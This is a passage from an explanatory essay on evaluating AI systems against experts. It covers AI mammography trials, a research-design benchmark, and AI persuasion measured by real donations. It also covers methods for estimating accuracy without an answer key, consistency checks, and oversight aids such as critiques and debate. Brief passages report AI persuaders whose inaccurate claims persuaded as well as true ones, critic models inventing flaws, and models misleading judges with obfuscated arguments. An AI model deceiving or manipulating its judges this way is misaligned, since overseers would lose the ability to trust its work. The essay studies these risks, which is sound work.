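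The direct remedy is to examine the women whom only the AI suspects. In *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) used software to score mammograms that radiologists had cleared, then invited women with the highest 6.9% of scores to join a trial. Of the 559 who had an MRI scan, 36 had cancer. A study of stored images would have counted most of these 36 as false alarms, at least at first. But the software also scores a woman's underlying risk and how well her breast tissue could hide a tumour, so a high score does not necessarily mean that it detected the cancer.

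In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) checked the cases an AI flagged during screening in a German programme with 15,356 participants. Every case that either radiologist or the AI flagged went to a meeting of radiologists, who decided whether to investigate. Screening found 115 cancers. The AI had flagged 102 of them, including 10 that neither radiologist had flagged. The two radiologists together had flagged 105, and the average single reader would have caught 88. The AI therefore did better than the average radiologist and about as well as a pair. It could have correctly flagged more than 102 cancers, because the study counted a case as negative if the meeting decided against further tests.

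### The Swedish screening trial

A randomised trial avoids verification bias by comparing groups of women instead of verdicts on the same scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 Swedish women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI software assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas for them. The trial tested radiologists using AI, so it does not show how well the AI would do alone.

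The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if there is no next one. These cancers come to light whether or not anyone acted on the AI's suspicions, so each is counted as a miss for the screening method used, although some are fast-growing tumours that no reader could have seen. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a difference of 12%, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not more than 20% worse, and it did. Confirming a true reduction of 12% would take about 590,000 women per group, more than ten times as many as the trial had.

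Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference that chance would produce about 3% of the time, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivity figures divide the cancers found at screening by those plus the interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives detection rates of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women, which reproduce the result for the AI group:

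$$\frac{6.4}{6.4 + 1.55} \approx 80.5\%.$$

If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Most of the gain therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from having fewer interval cancers.

Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet about 8.0 per 1,000 women were found in the AI group and 6.8 in the other. The rest of the second group's cancers may be found at its next screening, which would mean the AI helped radiologists find cancers earlier. Or the additional cancers in the AI group may be tumours that would never have caused harm, and finding those exposes women to needless treatment. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But slow-growing tumours also tend to be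 small, so later screening rounds will provide better evidence than tumour size.

### Research judgment measured in computing time

Comparison groups are easier to arrange in computer experiments, because several people and models can attempt the same problem from the same starting point. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used this setup to test how well models design experiments and interpret the results. It scored the finished work by its performance, whereas Baig and colleagues used experts' preferences.

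The benchmark has eight unpublished tasks in AI research, such as selecting text to train a language model. The person or model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. This keeps programming skill out of the comparison. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and must end within 120 hours. The final score comes from test data that the person or model being tested never sees.

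Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task after several paid hours of reading about the field, and the best attempt became the baseline. The experts could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results.

To compare two attempts, Jaffe and Sherburn take the lower of the two final scores and ask how much computing each side needed to reach it:

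$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{expert's GPU hours}}{\text{model's GPU hours}}.$$

If the expert used all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changed the result. Its attempts cost $282 on average, and the experts' cost $9,123, mostly in salaries.

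Comparing the model's average across all its attempts with the best human attempt at each task makes the baseline harder to beat. But only a few experts attempted each task, and the best of them may be well below the best in the field. The result supports the claim that Opus 5.5 used computing time better than the best of a small group of experts working without AI.

A multiplier of 2.3 also does not mean the results were 2.3 times as good. If scores rise slowly late in an attempt, a slightly better strategy can reach the expert's final score many hours sooner. The leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023. Someone who wants to save computing time and someone who wants the best final product would draw different conclusions from the same experiments.

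The tasks were unusually easy to score, whereas researchers in real projects often have to work out for themselves how to measure progress. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the running scores from two older models. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts never tried this harder version. The benchmark also does not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving, and it rewarded little originality. An AI grader examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no major component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either.

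### Persuasion measured in donations

The outcome of persuasion is the listener's reaction. A fundraiser who gets a donation has succeeded, even if a panel of fundraisers would have called the appeal clumsy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured persuasion by real donations. Participants had a text conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. A third group chatted about an unrelated subject, which showed how much people would give without persuasion.

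Compared with that group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The gap between the two is plausibly between 11.3 and 18.1 pence. This is strong evidence that the AI did better than the average canvasser from an experienced firm, at least in writing. Canvassers who usually talk to people in person might do better face to face, and it is easier to give away part of a bonus than money one already had.

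Three related experiments measured changes of opinion on political issues. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than 56 elite debaters did, four of them world champions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each of the 275 persuaders in the first two experiments, and the most persuasive was still 4 points behind the AI. The evidence therefore covers the best individuals in the group, although estimates for single people are imprecise.

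The AI's advantage came mostly from the volume of text it produced. It wrote nearly 300 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the AI chooses better arguments, though an employer who wants donations may not care about the reason for the advantage.

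The donation figures also depend on when donations are measured. When the researchers gave participants a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could not detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers. Counting donations can show who is better at raising money but not whether they told donors the truth, which a charity would also want to know. In the opinion experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to whether the partner had.

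### What outcomes leave open

A model may go out of use before the outcomes of its decisions are known. The Swedish trial enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published its results on interval cancers in January 2026. Screening is meant to prevent deaths, which would take even longer to count. Researchers can measure an earlier sign instead, as this trial did with interval cancers, but then the conclusion depends on how closely that sign follows the final goal.

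Rare disasters are hard to measure even without a delay. If a model makes $n$ decisions and no disaster follows, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 decisions without a disaster. Showing that a model halves that rate takes a trial with about 470,000 cases per group. A hospital could adopt a model that is better on ordinary days but much worse in a rare emergency, and not discover the weakness until the emergency happened.

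An outcome may also capture only part of what makes a decision good. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found in Lehnen and colleagues' study were of a comparatively slow-growing type. Four of the 13 cancers it missed were triple-negative, a type that tends to be aggressive. A simple count gives both types the same weight. To weight them differently, someone, probably a cancer specialist, has to decide how much worse it is to miss the aggressive type, and that judgment then becomes part of the reference standard.

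The hardest gap to close is Manheim's case, in which doctors won't give the better treatment. Suppose a model makes 100 proposals, of which 20 are better than anything the experts would have thought of. The experts recognise only 2 of those 20 and reject the rest as mistakes, but they approve 60 of the other 80, which resemble their own. A study of the 62 approved proposals will find that the model is about level with the experts. Even with accurate outcomes and years of follow-up, the study would not correct this finding, because the 18 better proposals that the experts rejected are never carried out.

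Random assignment can prevent this if it includes proposals that experts dislike. In the study by Si and colleagues, researchers had to carry out whichever idea they were assigned, regardless of how reviewers had scored it. A company could also try a random tenth of the proposals its experts reject and count each result ten times, which gives a fair estimate for all the rejected proposals. This is affordable for advertising slogans or computer experiments. In medicine, trials normally go ahead only when experts are unsure which treatment is better, which excludes cases where they are confident and wrong. In 1984, the Australian doctor Barry Marshall drank a culture of bacteria to show that they could inflame the stomach, contrary to the prevailing view of ulcers.

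## Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Many expert judgments cannot be checked against an outcome. But when several people or models answer the same questions, the pattern of their answers still contains information about how accurate each one is.

Suppose two experts and a model answer a long list of yes/no questions. Yes and no are equally common, both as right answers and among each rater's answers, and the raters' errors are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $a_i$ and $a_j$, some algebra shows that their rate of agreement $A_{ij}$ satisfies

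$$2A_{ij} - 1 = (2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1).$$

The quantity $2a-1$, the same factor by which a judge's random errors shrink a lead, is a rater's edge over guessing. If the experts agree with each other 70% of the time and the model agrees with each of them 75% of the time, the three equations give the model's edge:

$$(2a_M - 1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{1M}-1)(2A_{2M}-1)}{2A_{12}-1} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.4} = 0.625.$$

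The edge is therefore about 0.79, so the model is about 90% accurate. Each expert's edge is 0.63, so each is about 82% accurate. The earlier formula for two judges had to assume that they were equally accurate. A third rater gives us three agreement rates for three unknown accuracies, so we no longer need that assumption, but we still have to assume that the raters do better than chance.

Ranking the model and the first expert doesn't require the algebra. The model scores 75% against the second expert's answers, and the first expert scores 70%. The second expert's random mistakes pull both scores towards 50% but cannot change their order. Confirming a five-point gap takes about 780 questions, by the sample-size formula used for forecasts.

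A model that is more accurate than either expert should still defer to them when they agree on a different answer. In this example, that happens on 10% of the questions, and the model is right on only about 30% of those.

Some AI graders agree with human annotators more closely than the annotators agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) calls such models "super-consistent" and warns that its benchmark cannot show whether they are more capable or have lost some nuance. The formula implies that they are more capable, but only if its assumptions hold.

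### Anaesthetists, skin tests and X-rays

The assumption that answers are equally common leads to large errors when one answer is rare. If 1% of scans show a tumour, two radiologists who always answer "no" will agree every time. The formula would estimate their accuracy as 100%, although they miss every tumour. A better method estimates separately how often each rater makes each kind of mistake.

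Dawid and Skene (1979) published a method for estimating accuracy without an answer key in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Their example, as Walter and Irwig (1988) describe it in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, had five anaesthetists rate patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. The method starts with a guess at each patient's true grade, such as the majority opinion. It estimates each anaesthetist's error rates as if the guesses were correct, then uses those rates to improve the guesses, giving more weight to anaesthetists who seem reliable. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

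Each anaesthetist has 12 error rates, one for every way of mistaking one grade for another, so the method can account for individual habits. An anaesthetist who always rates patients one grade too harshly would often disagree with accurate colleagues, but her ratings would still be informative. With five anaesthetists, there are 60 error rates to estimate, which makes the results unstable unless there are many patients. Dawid and Skene checked the stability of their estimates by leaving out some raters and patients to see how much the estimates changed.

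Medical researchers often have only two tests to compare. Two yes/no tests on one group of people produce four counts. Because these add up to the size of the group, only three are independent, but there are five unknowns: each test's rate of false alarms, each test's rate of misses, and the share of people who have the disease. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by adding a second group in which the disease is more or less common. If the tests' error rates are the same in both groups, the second group adds three independent counts and only one unknown, for a total of six independent counts and six unknowns.

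They applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. One group came from a school district in the southern United States and the other from a sanatorium in Missouri. The method estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease. It also estimated, without ground truth, that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. These estimates were close to the rates the sanatorium study had found in 362 patients whose tuberculosis was proven by bacterial culture, where the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%.

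Hui and Walter also noted that a computer's diagnoses look worse than they are when researchers take a physician's diagnosis as correct. Their method could instead compare a model and a doctor at a family clinic and at a specialist hospital. Keeping each one's error rates the same at both sites would be difficult, though, because the hospital's patients are likely to have more advanced disease, which is easier to spot.

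The approach is now standard in some fields. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*, about a bacterium that infects pigs, says that the World Organisation for Animal Health recommends such methods for validating tests, but adds that the estimates depend on the statistical model behind them. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies Hui and Walter's idea to machine-learning classifiers. For large groups of classifiers, *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) shows that the covariance between any two different classifiers is the product of two numbers, one for each classifier, and that each classifier's accuracy can be worked out from its number.

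### Certifying a model against its annotators

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) introduces a test for superhuman accuracy that relies on weaker assumptions. It calculates an upper bound on the humans' accuracy and a lower bound on the model's. If the model's lower bound is above the humans' upper bound, the model is more accurate.

The ceiling comes from how often the annotators agree. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so their agreement rate is at least as high as the chance that both are right. That chance is at least the product of their accuracies, provided that one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be. Averaging over all pairs of $K$ annotators gives

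$$\text{average human accuracy} \le U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(\ell_i = \ell_j)},$$

where $\ell_i$ is annotator $i$'s label. For example, five annotators who agree on 70% of items cannot average more than 87%.

The sum includes each annotator's perfect agreement with herself, which makes the ceiling too high when there are few annotators. Xu and colleagues therefore also use an approximate ceiling that leaves these terms out. It is tighter, but the annotators' average accuracy can exceed it. If one of two annotators is always right and the other guesses on yes/no questions, they agree half the time, and the approximate ceiling is 71%, below their average accuracy of 75%.

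The model's floor is how often it matches the annotators' pooled label, such as their majority vote:

$$\text{model's accuracy} \ge L = P(\ell_M = \ell_G).$$

Here $\ell_M$ is the model's label and $\ell_G$ is the pooled label. This holds if, when the pooled label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. The usual benchmark score, which treats the pooled label as correct, would then understate the model's accuracy.

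Both bounds come from a limited number of items, so Xu and colleagues calculate a confidence score,

$$S = 1 - e^{-2Nt_u^2} - e^{-2Nt_l^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of items and $t_u$ and $t_l$ are allowances for chance error in the agreement rates behind the ceiling and the floor. A larger gap between the bounds leaves room for larger allowances. The score is a guaranteed minimum, so a score of 0.62 means a confidence of at least 62%.

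They applied the method to two well-known language tests. In SNLI, five annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SST-2, three annotators judged whether a passage was positive or negative. The best models in the comparison dated from around 2020.

| Test | Items | Model's floor | Strict human ceiling | Approximate human ceiling | Confidence score |
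|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 10,000 | 0.919 | 0.904 | 0.879 | 0.9999 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 0.971 | 0.960 | 0.939 | 0.62 |

Both models cleared even the strict ceiling, but the confidence scores use the approximate one. With the strict ceiling, the same formula gives about 0.71 for SNLI and a negative score for SST-2, which provides no guarantee. The formula is very conservative about chance error, so these low scores don't mean that the models were probably worse. A floor below the ceiling doesn't show who was more accurate either. For example, on a five-grade version of the sentiment test, the best model's floor was 0.591 and the approximate ceiling was 0.660.

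A certificate of this kind shows only that the model beats the average annotator. Annotators who average 88% might include one who is right 97% of the time, and the method would not detect it if the model were worse than her. Dawid and Skene's method estimates each rater's accuracy separately and could compare the model with the best of them, but it requires the stronger assumption that raters' errors are independent. Cunningham's point that no model can understand a sentence better than all competent readers together also applies to SNLI.

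To check their assumptions, Xu and colleagues ran two tasks with known answers, in which ten online workers looked at 100 pictures and named the most common colour or shape. The assumptions held, but these tasks don't test them in a field where people learn the same mistakes from shared textbooks and schools of thought. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions against a small set of true answers wherever someone can obtain them.

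### When experts and models share mistakes

Suppose five experts answer yes/no questions in a field where one widespread false belief points to the wrong answer on 20% of the questions. Each expert is right 30% of the time on those questions and 90% of the time on the rest. One model learned the belief from the field's writings and gets all of those questions wrong, but it is right on 95% of the rest. A second model doesn't have the belief and is right on 95% of all questions.

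| | True accuracy | Estimate from agreement | Bound by Xu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 78% | 87% | at most 90% |
| Model that shares the belief | 76% | 94% | at least 92% |
| Model free of the belief | 95% | 84% | at least 79% |

Both methods conclude that the first model is better than the experts, although it is actually slightly worse. The three-rater formula also ranks the second model below the experts, although that model is actually far better. The invented bounds for the first model (92%) and the experts (90%) are almost the same as the real bounds for SNLI, so a result like the SNLI result cannot by itself rule out shared errors.

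The first model violates the assumption behind the floor. When the pooled label is wrong, it is usually because of the false belief, and the model makes the same error. A language model trained on experts' writing is quite likely to behave this way. The second model is underrated because the experts' shared mistakes look like evidence of their accuracy, and its correct answers look like errors.

In a real example from Walter and Irwig, three radiologists examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. The first and third disagreed about 67 men, but each disagreed with the second about more than 110. The method estimated that the second radiologist missed 36% of true cases, compared with 24% and 25% for the other two. But Walter and Irwig point out that the second might have been using different criteria, or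 the other two might have been making the same mistakes. Three raters provide seven independent numbers, all of which are needed to estimate the seven unknowns, so there is no data left to test the assumption that the raters make errors independently.

A fourth rater provides spare data for checking whether raters share mistakes, but this helps less than one would hope. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated 504,000 data sets with four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. Ignoring this overlap typically made the estimated share of sick patients those two tests detect about nine percentage points too high. Standard checks detected a problem in roughly two thirds to three quarters of cases, but they identified the right pair only 10–12% of the time and wrongly flagged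 the other two tests in 50–65% of cases. An analyst who used such checks on two experts and two models could easily conclude that the wrong pair shared its mistakes.

AI models may be especially likely to make the same errors. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people and models labeled what had become of research questions in astronomy. The human readers' kappa with each other was 0.17. Two leading models from different companies reached 0.60 with each other but 0.21 with one of the human readings. Much greater accuracy could explain the models' higher agreement, but so could habits learned from similar training data. The study concludes that neither a human nor a model judge can be validated against people who agree this little. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which compared AI graders for a dental hygiene coach, likewise acknowledges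 that its screening cannot show whether any of them is correct.

Even a few true answers can show that an accuracy estimate is too high. If a laboratory could settle 100 randomly chosen questions from the invented field, the first model would probably get about 76 right. A model that was 94% accurate would almost never score that low. The answers have to come from something other than expert opinion, because a panel of the field's best experts would share the belief.

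### Rules that right answers must obey

Logical rules can reveal errors even when classifiers agree. If they all say that a photograph shows only a cat and also that it shows only a dog, at least one answer is wrong. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combined such rules with agreement rates to estimate the classifiers' accuracy. On four data sets, the estimates came within a few percent of the true values.

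Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) use only logical rules in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They look for groups of questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. If a model's answers break that relation, at least one is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

They tried this on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that is already far better than people. It rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Swapping the two players' positions and colours should not change the rating, and neither should playing the only legal move. If there are no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating the board should not change it either. Playing the engine's recommended move should leave the rating about the same, because the rating already assumes the best play.

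| What changed | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | Ratings differ by more than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% |
| Recommended move played | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| Only legal move played | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% |
| Players' positions swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |

Large errors were rare but sometimes extreme. In one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%. Even a beginner who couldn't judge the position can see that the two estimates contradict each other.

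The engine's results over whole games show that it is better than a grandmaster despite these failures. Violations reveal errors, but comparing a model with experts also requires knowing how often experts make them. Fluri and colleagues reported violation rates only for models.

Rare errors are also hard to find by trying positions at random. A method that repeatedly altered positions to make the engine's ratings less consistent found up to nine times as many serious failures as random testing. Having the engine search eight times as much before rating a position reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

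Forecasts have to obey the rules of probability. The chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%, and rewording a question should not change the answer. The men's 100-metre world record predicted for a later year cannot be slower than the one predicted for an earlier year. Fluri and colleagues also checked Bayes' rule, which requires $P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$. They scored violations from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

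| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording changes nothing | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall do so | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4's high rate of strong violations for Bayes' rule is partly due to the scoring. The measure takes a square root, so a difference of 0.04 between the two sides of the equation counts as strong. For an event and its opposite, the two probabilities have to miss a total of 100% by 20 percentage points to count as strong. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test.

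Bail decisions are different because people can disagree about them even when they know all the facts. Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 real suspects and created versions with better or worse criminal histories. For 78 suspects (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. It is hard to defend both decisions, whatever the right one was.

That last rule comes from common sense about justice, not from arithmetic, and such rules can be mistaken. A doctor might insist that an extra illness can never improve a patient's chance of survival. But if hospitals treat patients with that illness much more intensively, a model that predicts better survival for them could be right. When experts supply the rules, a consistency check can penalize a model for being more accurate than the experts, just as an answer key can.

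### Does consistency track accuracy?

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this for forecasts. They measured inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can bet against both and make a profit whatever happens. They applied ten checks to several language models, using questions whose outcomes were known by the time of the study, and compared the results with the models' Brier scores.

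More consistent models were generally more accurate, but the checks differed widely. The most informative one concerned conditional probabilities:

$$P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B).$$

Violations of this rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For the rule about an event and its opposite, the correlation was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, where the more consistent models tended to be less accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with the Brier score at only 0.55 and 0.38, so the best checks tracked accuracy more closely than this measure of general ability did. But Paleka and colleagues tested few models, and they acknowledge that stronger models tend to be better at both consistency and forecasting.

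A forecaster can pass some checks without knowing anything. If she answers 50% to every question, her probabilities for an event and its opposite always add up to 100%, and rewording a question never changes her answer. But she fails the conditional check, because half of 50% is 25%, and she would still answer 50%. This may be one reason the conditional check was more informative.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to make a model more accurate by making it more consistent. Their system asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted its forecasts to make them more consistent with one another. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks used to adjust them, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

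Arithmetic helps to explain why the gain was so small. Suppose a model's forecasts for an event and its opposite add up to $1 + d$. Subtracting $d/2$ from each improves their average Brier score by exactly $d^2/4$, whether or not the event happens. If the forecasts are 50% and 60%, $d$ is 0.1 and the improvement is 0.0025, compared with the 0.02 by which GPT-4.5 trailed the superforecasters on ForecastBench. A forecaster's largest errors usually come from misjudging the world, which can happen even when the forecasts are consistent with each other.

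By that standard, many of the models' contradictions were minor. In more than half of all cases, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, gave forecasts for an event and its opposite that were at least as inconsistent as 50% and 60%. In each of these cases, at least one forecast must be wrong, but not necessarily by much.

Passing a check proves much less than failing one. Fluri and colleagues warn that a model with no violations can still make errors, and developers can weaken the evidence further by training models on the checks. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the rule linking the two answers fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations in the rewording test rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Someone who checked only the first rule would have thought the model had become more coherent.

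Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, so anyone can look for contradictions in forecasts before their accuracy can be measured. But in the invented field, the model that shared the false belief could pass any number of such checks, as long as it applied the belief consistently.

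## Helping judges with critiques, debate and AI graders

A lawyer who couldn't write a brief as good as a model's may still be able to check the model's brief, particularly if another model shows her where to look. Researchers have proposed several such aids under the name *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI systems that may know more than their supervisors. Most are based on the assumption that work is easier to check than to produce.

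Some work is easier to check than to do. Anyone with a calculator can confirm a factorisation that took a computer days to find. But checking is not easier when it means doing the work again, as in Dunning's logic test, or when the main question is what the work leaves out. Help with checking also does more for rejecting bad work than for recognising superior work, because a single test can prove a program wrong but not right. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which provides annotated errors for research on oversight, warns that verifying AI solutions is often difficult even for specialists.

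*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares how well AI models solve problems with how well they judge answers. Models that solved 60–74% of a set of programming problems or logic puzzles could tell right answers from wrong ones 76–91% of the time. But a model that approved all its own answers would already be right 60–74% of the time, and the models' judging beats that baseline by less than it beats guessing.

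The best evidence on human judges comes from Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Some people answered directly, some answered after reading two other people's solutions, and some also read two critiques of those solutions. In mathematics, accuracy was 66% for direct answers, 83% after reading solutions and 91% after also reading critiques. Part of the gain comes from pooling several people's work, since a majority vote among five people who answered directly was right 82% of the time. Across the five subjects, answers given after reading critiques were two to nine percentage points more accurate than such a vote.

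On harder mathematics, the graduates scored 44% alone and a Qwen model scored 63%. People who read two of the model's solutions scored 69%, and those who also read its critiques scored 70%. A further layer of critiques lowered the score to 66%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 64 questions, so the scores of 69% and 70% would be only four or five questions above the model's.

### A critic that points out flaws

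The simplest aid is a critique. One model produces the work, and another looks for specific flaws and marks where they occur. The judge checks each objection, then judges the work. A biologist who can't tell whether an experimental plan is good overall may be able to confirm that it lacks a control group.

*FindTheFlaws* describes a 2022 experiment in which people who saw a model's critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than they found alone. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research showing that critics sometimes invent problems, and that larger models become better critics but also produce work that is harder to criticise.

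Elasky and colleagues ran their own experiment on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic of equal strength agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the strong model argued for its answer and there was no critic. The researchers scored the judges on how well they recognised right answers and wrong answers, weighting the two equally.

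The critic improved this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings and had no effect in the other two. Gemini 3 Flash, which solved only 12.5% of the puzzles, became better at judging answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5%. In the successful pairings, judges approved fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first message added no benefit.

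In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These judges also checked less once they had a critic. One judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Five pairings are too few to show which problem mattered more. An expert panel could go wrong in the same way if it accepted a critic's claim of a flaw without checking it.

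A critique can also make judges think alike. In a trial too small to prove much, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gave four people the same AI critique of a conference paper. They rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Judges who read the same critique no longer make independent errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

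### Two models that argue opposite sides

In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to a question, so the judge sees a case for each. The copies write their arguments at the same time, then read and rebut each other's, and the judge picks the more convincing side. Irving and others proposed the method in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that is right, training a model to win debates will reward it for being honest.

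Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a long story. Later studies found a benefit when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but little when the judge could read it too. Debate may have helped mainly because the debaters quoted passages the judge needed. That would be less useful to an expert who has all the evidence but cannot interpret it.

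Two recent experiments tested people who started with mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while advice from a single AI arguing for one answer lowered it slightly. AI judges told to imitate particular kinds of people were 78.5% accurate with debate, compared with 70.1% for the human participants.

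In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge pairs of statements on ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over three turns of up to 100 words each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it ($p = 0.028$). With a single adviser arguing for the right answer half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

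The improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the judges began below 50%, so tossing a coin would also have raised their score. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and 92 people tossing coins would get at least 57.6% right about one time in eleven. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, gave a better result of 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves brought no improvement.

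Debate did not consistently help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also formed panels of AI judges and gave some members false beliefs about the subject. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge who was right switched to the majority's answer 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a lone judge who was wrong. In panels that mixed different models, lone judges who were wrong switched more often than those who were right. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven did not make their final verdicts significantly more accurate.

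### Splitting the work into parts

A judge who can't assess a 200-page report might be able to assess each page. In task splitting, a model or a person breaks the work into smaller questions, a judge checks the answer to each one, and someone combines the results. The questions can be split further until each is simple enough to judge. In a related approach, called recursive reward modelling in the 2022 literature, people supervise a model with help from an assistant that raises relevant points, and then supervise the assistant in the same way.

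A judge who is right about each step of an argument 99% of the time, with independent errors, will be right about every step of a 50-step argument only 61% of the time ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$). A model could therefore mislead her with a long argument in which every step looks plausible and the flaw is too hard to locate. Researchers call these *obfuscated arguments*, and some newer forms of debate are designed to prevent them.

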